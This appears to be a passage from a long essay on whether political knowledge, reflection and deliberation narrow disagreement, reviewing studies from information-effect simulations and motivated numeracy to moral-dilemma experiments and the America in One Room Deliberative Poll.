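Suppose a country has two equally large parties, and a survey asks whether people support a carbon tax. Let k be a person's score on the knowledge test, from 0 to 1, and let P be 0 for supporters of the left party and 1 for supporters of the right party. The researcher fits this model:

support (%) = 50 + 30k − 10P − 20(k × P)

Among left-party supporters, support rises from 50% at the bottom of the knowledge scale to 80% at the top. Among right-party supporters, it rises only from 40% to 50% because of the interaction term. If the average knowledge score is 0.4 on the left and 0.6 on the right, actual support is 62% on the left and 46% on the right. Setting everyone's knowledge score (k) to 1 raises support to 80% on the left and 50% on the right.

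Now suppose that knowledge matters more on the right, and that the model is instead

support (%) = 58 + 10k − 36P + 30(k × P)

The actual figures are the same as before, but the simulated ones are 68% and 62%.

| | Actual support | Fully informed, knowledge matters more on the left | Fully informed, knowledge matters more on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left party | 62% | 80% | 68% |
| Right party | 46% | 50% | 62% |
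| Everyone | 54% | 65% | 65% |
| Gap between parties | 16 points | 30 points | 6 points |

Overall support rises by 11 points in both cases, but the gap between the parties nearly doubles in one and shrinks by more than half in the other. A change in overall opinion therefore doesn't show whether knowledge would narrow the gap between the parties. Disagreement among individuals falls slightly in both cases. Measured by the variance of answers to a yes-or-no question, which is p × (1 − p) where p is the share in favour, it drops from 0.248 to 0.228.

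### How far opinion moves

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the method to policy questions from American surveys in 1988 and 1992. He found that polls often misrepresent the mix of views in society because people know little about politics and some groups know much less than others. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that in a later book by Althaus, simulated opinion differed from actual opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The simulated informed public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights but more conservative on moral issues and the limits of government. On nearly half the questions about governance, the simulation changed the most popular answer or otherwise altered the collective preference.

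The effects on votes are usually smaller. Ahlstrom-Vij collects these estimates from other researchers and adds his own for the Brexit referendum:

| Vote | Estimated information effect |
|---|---|
| US presidential elections | Democrats did almost 2 points better, and incumbents almost 5 points better, than they would have with informed voters |
| Six Canadian elections | 2.3 points on average across parties; one result would probably have changed |
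| Six Swedish elections | Parties of the right would have gained 2.7 points on average; two results would probably have changed |
| European Parliament elections in Denmark, Finland and Sweden | 3.5 points on average across parties |
| UK referendum on EU membership, 2016 | 4.3 points |

Small changes in the total can hide large changes among individuals, because voters who would switch in opposite directions cancel each other out. Bartels's study of the elections from 1972 to 1992, described in *The Irrational Electorate* in The Wilson Quarterly, found that voters' actual choices were about halfway between those they would have made if fully informed and those they would have made by tossing a coin.

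Information effects may also be getting smaller. *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, a guide to the method, describes a study in which Ahlstrom-Vij found that they shrank in the United States between 2004 and 2016 for party preference and for opinions on immigration, gun laws and adoption by same-sex couples. He takes this as evidence of a "post-truth" era, in which facts matter less to political opinions. But people who know little about politics may instead have become better at picking up their party's position. Under either explanation, the parties can be far apart even if informed and uninformed people differ less than they used to.

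### Why informed partisans may be further apart

In many surveys, Democrats and Republicans who know a lot about politics disagree more than those who know little. The political scientist John Zaller suggested in 1992 that this happens because people who follow politics hear more of what politicians say and mostly accept messages from their own side. On this account, whether well-informed people disagree less than others depends partly on whether politicians agree. When leaders of both parties supported the Vietnam War in the early 1960s, attentive liberals and conservatives both tended to support it. After the leaders divided over the war, so did attentive liberals and conservatives.

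Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, whose gun-control study came up earlier, argued that knowledge itself makes people more biased because it gives them "greater ammunition" for arguing against facts they dislike. The philosopher Michael Hannon suggests instead that strong partisanship causes both the knowledge and the bias, much as devoted football fans both know the league table and dispute the referee's decisions. If Hannon is right, teaching people about politics need not make them more partisan. Ahlstrom-Vij adds that even if knowledge does make people stubborn, their stubbornness could be useful because it protects them from misinformation. But it would also protect their beliefs from their opponents' good arguments.

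People may also disagree more when they are informed because they better understand which policies serve their values. In one version of the car-free city example, a study made A and B disagree more for this reason. A survey that found a wide gap among informed citizens could not by itself show whether the cause was this, party loyalty or biased reasoning.

Stagnaro and Amsalem point out in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* that the usual evidence that learning facts drives people apart is only a correlation. They tested the effect experimentally and found that knowledge can reduce polarization. This fits the randomized experiments in the previous section better than it fits Taber and Lodge's explanation.

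### Motivated numeracy

The best-known evidence that ability makes partisans more biased comes from a 2012 study by Dan Kahan and his colleagues. It found that Americans who scored higher on scientific knowledge and number skills were, on average, no more worried about climate change than other Americans. But the gap in concern between people with egalitarian, communal outlooks and people with hierarchical, individualist ones was wider among those with the highest scores.

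Kahan's explanation is that people have more to gain from agreeing with their friends than from being right about the climate. One person's belief has almost no effect on global warming, but someone with the wrong opinion can lose the trust of friends and colleagues. People who are good with evidence can use that skill to defend the view their group expects of them. Kahan doesn't think people do this with every scientific question. For example, Americans of all political views agree that antibiotics work against bacterial infections.

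The 2012 survey couldn't show how people used their skills, so Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a difficult problem. Some participants read about an invented trial of a skin cream and saw these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

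The rash improved for 223 of the 298 people who used the cream (75%) and for 107 of the 128 who didn't (84%), so people who used the cream were more likely to get worse. The cream seems to work if the difference in group sizes is overlooked, because 223 is much larger than both 107 and 75, the number of users whose rash got worse. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column labels so that the same numbers favoured the cream.

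The rest saw the same numbers in a table about cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In one version crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, and in the other it was more likely to rise. Participants also took a test of numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers.

When the data were about a skin cream, more numerate people gave the right answer more often. When the data were about a gun ban, numeracy helped mainly if the right answer suited the person's politics. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data supported their side than if the data contradicted it. Among less numerate partisans, the difference was about 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people looked past the tempting wrong answer when they disliked it but accepted it when it suited them, a pattern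 called motivated numeracy.

### Later tests

Other researchers have mostly failed to find the same pattern. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts six papers that failed to replicate it, three with mixed results, and one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia. One of the mixed results is the direct replication by Emil Persson and colleagues, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which others describe as a failure. In another of the tests, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other topics. Democrats and Republicans interpreted them about equally well, whichever conclusion the numbers supported.

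A failed replication does not always contradict the original result, because a small study can miss an effect that exists. *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a reply to one of the failed replications from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, recommends checking whether the two results are statistically different. Kahan also argued that some of the failed replications used samples that didn't represent typical Americans.

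Stagnaro and colleagues designed their test to meet these objections. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, about twice as many as in the original study, and one of the original authors confirmed that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw a table with the original numbers, presented as data on one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

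People showed partisan bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy almost equally whether the answer suited their politics or not (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). For gun control, the topic of the original study, the bias was 19 points among people with below-median numeracy and 2 points among the rest. That is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, although the difference could be due to chance. This study is stronger evidence than the original, and its results make it seem unlikely that more numerate people are generally more biased.

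### Loyalty or prior beliefs

Even where numerate people do show more bias, the cause may be their prior beliefs about the facts rather than political loyalty. Someone who has read a good deal about guns may sincerely believe that bans reduce crime. She checks the arithmetic when a table seems to show otherwise, as she might with a surprising restaurant bill, but not when it seems to confirm what she expected. Because Democrats and Republicans usually start with different beliefs about guns, this habit would look like party loyalty.

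Stagnaro and colleagues had asked participants about their prior beliefs. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer matched those beliefs, and about 8 points more likely when it suited their political identity. Each estimate is adjusted for the other. Neither bias was larger among more numerate people.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, got a different result from 1,000 adults recruited through an online marketplace. They found motivated numeracy when they classified people by whether they already thought gun control reduced crime, but not when they classified them by political identity. This supports the prior-belief explanation, but it is weaker evidence because the sample was less representative and they registered their plans only after analysing the first 429 participants.

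Some of the bias may come from the difficulty of the problem. People who can't work out what a table means, or don't want to make the effort, may answer from what they already believe. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, using invented data on Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism in German towns. Instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Yu and Opfer found that accuracy was 75% higher when they showed the numbers as shaded lines instead of a table, whether or not the data suited the participants' politics.

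All these experiments measure disagreement about what a table shows, not about whether a gun ban would be right.

### What a knowledge score leaves out

The simulations treat differences between informed and uninformed people as effects of information. But people who score well on knowledge tests are also, on average, richer, older and more educated. Researchers can adjust for those traits, but not for traits the survey didn't measure, such as curiosity or a taste for argument. Suppose that, in the first version of the carbon-tax example, only half of the relationship between knowledge and support comes from knowledge, and the rest comes from an interest in politics that teaching wouldn't change. Teaching everyone would then raise support to 71% on the left and 48% on the right, a gap of 23 points rather than the 30 that the model predicts.

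The model also relies on guesswork for groups in which few people scored full marks. And it assumes that parties would campaign as they do now even if every voter were an expert.

People who know a lot about politics in general may not know the facts relevant to a particular policy. A person may know who the chief justice is and still believe that crime is rising when it is falling. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, combined surveys with randomized experiments and found that specific facts, such as the direction of the crime rate or the share of the budget spent on foreign aid, affected people's political judgments. Scores for general knowledge did not adequately capture this effect. The facts had the largest effect on people who already knew a lot about politics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge mainly helps people resist new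 information.

Someone can also know every relevant fact without having thought much about the question. No test of political knowledge measures whether a person has weighed clean air against lost trade or ever considered the matter from a shopkeeper's point of view. The organisers of Deliberative Polls try to find out what people would think after considering an issue fully, so they give participants time and discussion as well as facts.

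## Whether thinking harder moves moral judgments in one direction

Psychologists have mostly used sacrificial dilemmas like Switch and Footbridge to study how reflection affects moral judgments. Many expected reflection to favour sacrificing one person to save several.

Even if they are right, reflection could change the average judgment without reducing disagreement. Suppose 30% of people would push the man off the footbridge, and an hour's thought raises the figure to 50%. The variance of the yes-or-no answers, p × (1 − p), then rises from 0.21 to 0.25, so people disagree more. If it raised the figure from 50% to 70% instead, the variance would fall by the same amount. Most experiments on reflection report only averages.

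### The dual-process theory

Philosophers call a moral judgment utilitarian if it favours whatever does the most good, and deontological if it follows a rule or respects a right even when violating it would do more good. According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, the two kinds of judgment come from different mental processes. The thought of pushing a man to his death to save five others sets off an automatic emotional reaction against it, while working out that five deaths are worse than one takes deliberate effort. If so, people who think harder should be more willing to push him. Greene also argues that utilitarian judgments are more reliable because they rest on reasoning, but many philosophers reject this conclusion.

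The labels describe answers, not the people who give them. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* that utilitarianism also requires helping strangers as much as one's own family, which these dilemmas don't test. Someone might push the man out of concern for the five, or because hurting people doesn't bother them much.

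### Rushing people, distracting them and asking twice

If utilitarian judgments take effort, people should make fewer of them when they are rushed, tired or distracted. Experimenters have set time limits, deprived people of sleep and had them remember patterns of dots while they answered. Others have tried to encourage effort, for instance by printing the dilemmas in a hard-to-read font. Patil and colleagues list twelve papers whose results fit Greene's theory and ten whose results don't, including one by Greene and his colleagues.

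Response times don't clearly support the theory either. *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas* (Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo, 2019) cites an analysis of 26 datasets by Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay, which favoured the simpler explanation that people answer slowly when the considerations are nearly balanced for them, whichever answer they give. Rosas and colleagues varied how much good the killing would do. People who approved of it reported more inner conflict than those who didn't when it would save only five people, but less when it would save 100,000 and the victim was going to die anyway.

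People who refuse the sacrifice also seem to notice its benefits without much effort. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) compared ordinary dilemmas with reversed ones, in which the only way to save one person was to kill five. Refusing is easy in the reversed version, because the rule against killing and the number of lives both favour it. People who refused in the ordinary version were less confident about their decision, so they must have taken the five lives into account. They were still less confident when they had to memorize a complex dot pattern at the same time.

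In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys (2018) asked participants for two answers to each dilemma. Participants gave the first under a tight deadline while holding a dot pattern in memory, and the second with no time limit. Most of those who accepted the sacrifice after reflection had already accepted it in their first answer. If considered answers mostly repeat the first ones, reflection can't change the average or the spread of judgments much.

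De Neys makes the general case in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, questioning the assumption that some answers come only from deliberation. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) accepts that sacrificial dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks there are two distinct processes, one emotional and one rational, and relies mainly on studies of people with brain damage. He writes that his theory "gets much right, but needs revision". Without the contrast between fast and slow, the theory no longer gives a clear reason to expect that more time for thought will produce more utilitarian answers.

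### Puzzles before dilemmas

Another way to make people reflect is to give them puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Someone who has just caught herself making such a mistake may be more careful with the next question, even if it is a moral one.

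Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, gave people three such puzzles either before or after three dilemmas. In one, a submarine captain has to shoot a dying crewman so that the oxygen will last for the rest of the crew. Participants rated the killings from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Those who did the puzzles first averaged 3.77 and the others 3.25, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations.

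In *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene*, Pereira (2024) repeated the experiment with newer puzzles that fewer people would know and summarised earlier attempts by Attie and Knobe (2017) and Fereday (2019).

| Study | People | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Attie and Knobe | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.13 |
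| Fereday | 82 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.08 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 | −0.18 |

The average effect in the three replications, weighted by sample size, is 0.01 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Paxton and his colleagues replicated their result in 2014 with another dilemma, but judging by their statistics, the comparison included only 17 people.

In Attie and Knobe's data, the standard deviation of the ratings was 1.52 among people who did the puzzles first and 1.50 among the rest, so the puzzles did not bring individuals' ratings closer together.

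The puzzles may also do more than prompt reflection. In *Can induced reflection affect moral decision-making?*, Spears, Okan and colleagues gave some participants the reflection test and others a numeracy test whose questions had no tempting wrong answers. Some people in each group learned which of their answers were wrong and had a second try. This feedback improved scores on both tests, but it led to more utilitarian choices only after the numeracy test. Doing arithmetic may simply make people more inclined to count lives.

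In a second experiment, Paxton and colleagues gave people either a strong or a weak argument defending consensual sex between adult siblings. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when people had extra time to think about it. A later paper with the same main title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), reports two larger replications with 347 and 717 Czech students. In both, two minutes of thought made no difference to the effect of the argument. In the larger one, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive with or without the extra time. The original result would have been good evidence that reflection helps people respond to reasons if it had replicated.

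### People who are reflective by habit

Solving a few puzzles is likely to affect people's thinking less than a lifelong habit of reflection, so Patil and colleagues compared people who already differed in reasoning ability and style. Across eight studies with 4,204 participants, people who reasoned better and people who were keener to reason were more inclined towards utilitarian answers.

Several of the studies used a method called process dissociation to find out why. Participants judge some dilemmas in which causing harm does more good than bad and others in which it doesn't. A person who refuses to cause harm in both is following a rule against it, and a person who accepts it only in the first kind is responding to the outcome. Each person gets a separate score for each tendency. Better reasoners paid more attention to outcomes, but reasoning was unrelated to aversion to causing harm,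 so better reasoners don't seem to be merely colder.

Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not all who ponder count costs*, used the same method and found that people who did well on arithmetical puzzles like the bat and ball had stronger utilitarian tendencies, but not stronger deontological ones. People who did well on logical syllogisms had stronger tendencies of both kinds. If careful thinkers feel both considerations more strongly, they could remain as divided as anyone else about which should take priority.

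The link may also arise because reflective people are more tolerant in general, so that they call the sacrifice permissible without thinking anyone ought to make it. Gouiran and Cova (2024) explore this possibility in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*. Familiarity with the dilemmas may also contribute. In Pereira's sample, people who already knew them accepted the killings more readily (a correlation of 0.30) and also solved more of the puzzles (0.33).

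Another possibility is that reflection favours whichever answer is counterintuitive. In Footbridge that is the utilitarian answer, but when a lie would prevent harm, most people's first thought is to lie, and the counterintuitive answer is to obey the rule and tell the truth. *On the Wrong Track* describes a brain-imaging study in which refusing to lie in such cases produced brain activity very similar to that for agreeing to push the man. On this view, the direction in which reflection moves people depends on their first intuition. But Spears and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people who scored high on the reflection test gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas about white lies as well.

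### Thinking about reasons

Experiments that use only standard dilemmas cannot show why a person refuses to push. The person may care little about the five, care a great deal about the rule against killing, or simply dislike intervening. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues designed the CNI model to distinguish these explanations. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) defines the model's three quantities as sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction over action (I).

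The method needs four versions of each dilemma. The benefits of acting are either larger or smaller than the costs, and a moral norm either forbids the action (don't lie) or demands it (help those in need). The model assumes that a person decides by the consequences with probability C. If not, she follows the norm with probability N. If she does neither, she stays passive with probability I and acts otherwise. Let

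g = (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

be the probability that she acts merely because she leans towards action. The probability of acting is then

- g + C, if a norm forbids the action but the benefits are larger
- g, if a norm forbids it and the costs are larger
- g + C + (1 − C) × N, if a norm demands it and the benefits are larger
- g + (1 − C) × N, if a norm demands it but the costs are larger.

C is the amount by which larger benefits raise the probability of acting, whatever the norm. Suppose C is 0.2, I is 0.5, and reflection raises N from 0.3 to 0.5.

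| Version of the dilemma | Would act before | Would act after |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids, benefits larger | 48% | 40% |
| Norm forbids, costs larger | 28% | 20% |
| Norm demands, benefits larger | 72% | 80% |
| Norm demands, costs larger | 52% | 60% |

In both columns, larger benefits raise acceptance by 20 points, so people's sensitivity to consequences hasn't changed. Only the first row resembles Footbridge. A researcher who used only dilemmas of that kind would see acceptance fall by 8 points and might wrongly conclude that people had stopped caring about consequences.

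Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) applied the model in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*. As Kara-Yakoubian (2025) recounts in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, the team ran three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, who each judged 48 dilemmas. The team told some participants to think about reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions. In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. It made them more sensitive to consequences only in the second experiment.

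The time people took did not explain the effect. In the third experiment, another group had to think about their intuitions and did not become more sensitive to norms. What people think about therefore seems to matter more than how long they think. This is nearly the opposite of what the dual-process theory originally predicted, although the researchers did not control which reasons people thought of.

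Baron and Goodwin dispute the model in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. They object that some of the dilemmas are ambiguous, so a treatment might change how people understand a story, which would appear in the model as a change in how much they care about norms. Most participants classify the stories as the experimenters do, but Baron and Goodwin consider this too weak a safeguard, since a minority who read them differently could affect the results. These objections leave open whether reflection makes people care more about norms, but they don't restore the evidence that it favours utilitarian answers.

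### Abortion, vaccines and genetically modified crops

*Does Momentary Outcome-Based Reflection Shape Bioethical Views?* (Isern-Mas, Bystranowski and colleagues, 2024) studied seven real controversies, including abortion, vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Many bioethicists with liberal views on these questions also judge actions by their outcomes, so the researchers wondered whether thinking about outcomes would make other people more liberal too. They asked participants to reflect on factual questions underlying each dispute, then compared the participants' moral views with those they had given a week earlier.

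This is one of the few studies to test the average and the spread separately, and neither changed. Participants' answers to the factual questions helped to predict their moral views afterwards, so they did use the outcomes in their reasoning. But nobody gave them the answers, and people who work out a policy's effects for themselves can reach different conclusions. In the car-free city example, A and B would each have estimated the benefit and the cost on their own and still disagreed about as much as before.

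### Judging without knowing who you are

Other experiments tell people how to think. Rawls proposed that people choose principles for society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) turned this idea into an exercise in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. In the Footbridge version, participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people involved, and said what they would want out of pure self-interest. Pushing gives them a five-in-six chance of surviving, compared with one in six otherwise. They then judged the ordinary dilemma, and approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise. The exercise also led people to favor the greater good more often in a medical dilemma, a real choice between charities, and rules for self-driving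 cars.

In the self-driving car case, the researchers tested whether the arithmetic alone could explain the result. A comparison group did the same kind of exercise with the odds reversed, imagining a nine in ten chance of being the lone passenger and a one in ten chance of being among the nine pedestrians. This group then gave fewer utilitarian answers than people who had imagined an equal chance of being anyone involved.

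*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) applied the exercise to a dilemma from the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived moments before a 25-year-old, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Someone with an even chance of being either patient can expect 7.5 more years of life if the doctor treats the older one and 27.5 if the doctor treats the younger. The larger of the two experiments included 1,256 people in its main analysis. The table gives the share who thought it acceptable to treat the younger patient.

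| Age of participant | No exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |
| Everyone | 53% | 61% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups fell from 33 points to almost zero, but only 37 people over 60 did the exercise and passed the comprehension check. Almost half of those assigned to the exercise failed a check, compared with about one in eight of the others, so the people who remained after exclusions may no longer have been comparable across the two conditions. Including those who failed, the gap still shrank from 32 points to 8.

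Disagreement among individuals hardly changed. After the exercise, people still split 61 to 39. On the rating scale, the confidence intervals for the full sample imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.75 points both with and without the exercise. The gap between age groups could close without much effect on overall disagreement because age accounted for only about 5% of the variance in yes-or-no answers to begin with.

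The exercise also steers people towards a particular answer. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone affected will usually want whatever saves the most lives or years, which is what utilitarianism recommends. Rawls did not let the people behind his veil assume equal chances, and he thought they would reject utilitarianism. Many participants also distinguished what they wanted behind the veil from what they thought was moral. Behind the veil, 77% wanted the doctor to treat the younger patient, but only 61% then judged it morally acceptable. The experiment is good evidence that impartial thinking can remove a bias towards one's own group, but weaker evidence about what people would conclude if they reflected in their own way.

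### People who reflect for a living

Moral philosophers have thought about trolley cases for years, so their judgments should show some of the effects of long reflection. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested how stable those judgments are in studies published in 2012 and 2015. People tend to judge diverting a trolley more harshly if they have first read about pushing a man off a bridge. The order doesn't affect whether either act is right, but it influenced philosophers about as much as other academics.

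In the second study, some participants had to pause and consider different versions of the case before answering, but this did not reduce the order effect. Philosophers who called themselves experts on the question were no less susceptible. At least some disagreement therefore comes from how a case happens to be presented, an influence that neither a pause nor years of training removes. However, *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* notes that these order effects are small on a seven-point scale, and far smaller than the changes of opinion that ended support for slavery.

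In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers around the world, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 63% said one should divert the trolley and 13% said one shouldn't. On Footbridge, 22% would push the man and 56% would not. The rest gave other answers or were undecided. On moral theory, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism) and 37% virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Respondents could choose more than one theory.

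Among philosophers who took a side, about 83% would divert the trolley and 28% would push the man off the footbridge, compared with 81% and 51% of the website visitors in 42 countries. Philosophers agree with one another about Footbridge more than the visitors do, but most of them oppose pushing, whereas the dual-process theory predicts that reflective people will be more willing to push. The comparison is rough because the questions and samples differed. Philosophers may also have learned the standard verdict along with the arguments for treating the two cases differently.

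The three-way split over the theories themselves gives no sign of convergence. A call for papers on The Experimental Philosophy Blog cites the 2009 and 2020 surveys as evidence that philosophy lacks efficient ways to reach consensus on long-standing problems. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because philosophers concentrate on questions that are still open and earn recognition by disagreeing in interesting ways. Nobody knows how far apart these philosophers would have been without their training.

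### Minutes in a laboratory, years outside it

Someone who still expects reflection to bring people together can reply that these experiments hardly test it. Participants spend two minutes with an argument or solve three puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, whereas a person might rethink euthanasia over months of caring for a dying parent. Participants also have nothing at stake, and many have seen the dilemmas before. Jansson and Strimling point out that moral opinions in the United States have become more liberal in recent decades too quickly for generational replacement to explain, so individuals must have changed their minds.

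This is a fair objection to anyone who concludes from the experiments that long reflection does nothing, but it isn't evidence that long reflection produces agreement. Over those decades people also argued with friends, watched television and got to know gay colleagues, and no survey can separate out how much private thought contributed. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* similarly argues, against philosophers who credit reasoning with moral progress, that the small effects found in laboratories can't establish that reasoning caused such large changes. A proper test would randomly assign some people to months of structured reflection and measure both the average and the spread of their views at the end.

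Long experience can teach people how decisions turn out, which they can't learn just by thinking about Footbridge. In the experiments in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, people made realistic moral decisions and saw the results. They learned to rely more on rules or more on weighing costs and benefits, depending on which had led to outcomes they considered good. People who saw similar results and judged them similarly could therefore come to agree on how to decide, while people whose experiences differed could learn opposite lessons.

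## What Deliberative Polls do to disagreement

In most of the experiments on information and reflection, people read an article or thought alone for a few minutes. A Deliberative Poll usually lasts a long weekend and adds discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method. Participants don't have to reach agreement, so their views can move further apart.

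### The procedure

1. The organisers choose policy proposals and write a briefing with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks it for accuracy and balance.
2. A polling organisation recruits a random sample of the public and surveys everyone who will take part. Where possible, it also surveys a control group.
3. The participants receive the briefing and come together, and the organisers assign them at random to small groups.
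4. In each group, a trained moderator covers the arguments in the briefing, invites others, and gives no hint of a personal view. Nobody votes or raises a hand. Instead, the group agrees on questions for the experts.
5. All the groups then meet in one room, where experts who disagree with one another answer the questions.
6. After the last session, participants fill in the original questionnaire again in private. The control group does so at about the same time.

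Participants fill out the questionnaire privately and don't vote, which reduces the pressure to side with the majority. Fishkin also expects the setting to change how people reason. Participants have to explain their reasons to a dozen strangers, and the psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their judgments.

### America in One Room

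*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports a large American example. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in groups of about 13, discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 voters served as controls. Everyone rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

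The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. For each of these, at least 15% of Democrats chose the most extreme rating at one end of the scale, and at least 15% of Republicans chose the opposite extreme. Most members of each party who had an opinion also leaned towards their party's end. Five of the 26 concerned immigration, and the table shows the average ratings before and after the weekend.

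| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Give aid to reduce poverty and violence in Central America | 7.45 → 7.19 | 3.77 → 4.73 | 3.68 → 2.46 |
| Issue more visas to low-skilled workers | 7.28 → 8.17 | 4.52 → 6.38 | 2.76 → 1.79 |
| Keep DACA, which protects people who came illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
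| Make undocumented immigrants go home before they can apply to return | 3.26 → 2.44 | 7.93 → 5.32 | 4.67 → 2.88 |

All five gaps shrank, by between 23% and 38%. But the parties moved towards each other only on aid to Central America, where the Democrats' small change could be due to chance. On the other four proposals, both parties became more favourable to immigrants, and the gap shrank because Republicans moved two to three times as far. Democrats may have moved less partly because they had less room to rise. On DACA, for instance, they began at 8.74 out of 10.

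On several economic proposals, Democrats moved further than Republicans. Democrats' average rating of "baby bonds", a sum the government would invest for every newborn, fell from 6.82 to 3.51 and Republicans' fell from 2.68 to 1.35, which cut the gap from 4.14 points to 2.16. Support for a $15 minimum wage also fell in both parties, but it fell more among Democrats, who had favored it, and the gap shrank from 5.05 points to 3.77.

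The same people, following the same procedure, did not come closer on every issue. Ratings of the Green New Deal, a plan for major investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, fell slightly among Democrats (8.1 to 7.94) and more among Republicans (3.5 to 2.96). The gap between the parties grew from 4.59 to 4.98, although that increase could be due to chance. The parties also did not come closer on expanding oil and gas production.

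The gap shrank by more than chance would explain on 18 of the 26 polarized proposals, while the control group's attitudes barely changed. On the 21 less polarized proposals, it did so on only five.

These figures concern the gap between parties. For two parties of equal size, the gap is related to disagreement among individuals as follows:

variance among individuals = average variance within the parties + (gap / 2)²

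On refugees, the last term falls from 3.5 to 1.4, so individuals also disagreed less unless members of the same party came to disagree more with one another. That could have happened, because Republicans who had rated the refugee proposal 10 gave it an average of 6.49 afterwards, and some of them may have stayed at 10 while others dropped to 3.

### When both parties end up in favour

Fishkin and colleagues also count two parties as depolarized when their averages end up on the same side of the midpoint, even if the gap between them has grown. Parties that moved from 4 and 6 to 6 and 9 would count as depolarized, although their gap grew from 2 points to 3.

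The definition makes sense for a legislator who wants to know whether both parties' voters would accept a bill, but it doesn't measure convergence. It affected only one result. Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 4.24 to 6.15, and Democratic support rose from 7.16 to 8.56. The gap shrank by half a point, which was not statistically significant. The researchers still counted the proposal because both parties now favoured it, which raised their total from 18 to 19.

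Among partisans who had started at 0 or 10, the two camps moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this was inevitable because people at the ends of the scale can only move inward, but the deliberators converged more than the controls did on every proposal.

### Ten months later

In their follow-up study, Fishkin and colleagues asked the policy questions again in July 2020. They had combined each person's answers to the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows the deliberators' average scores.

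| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
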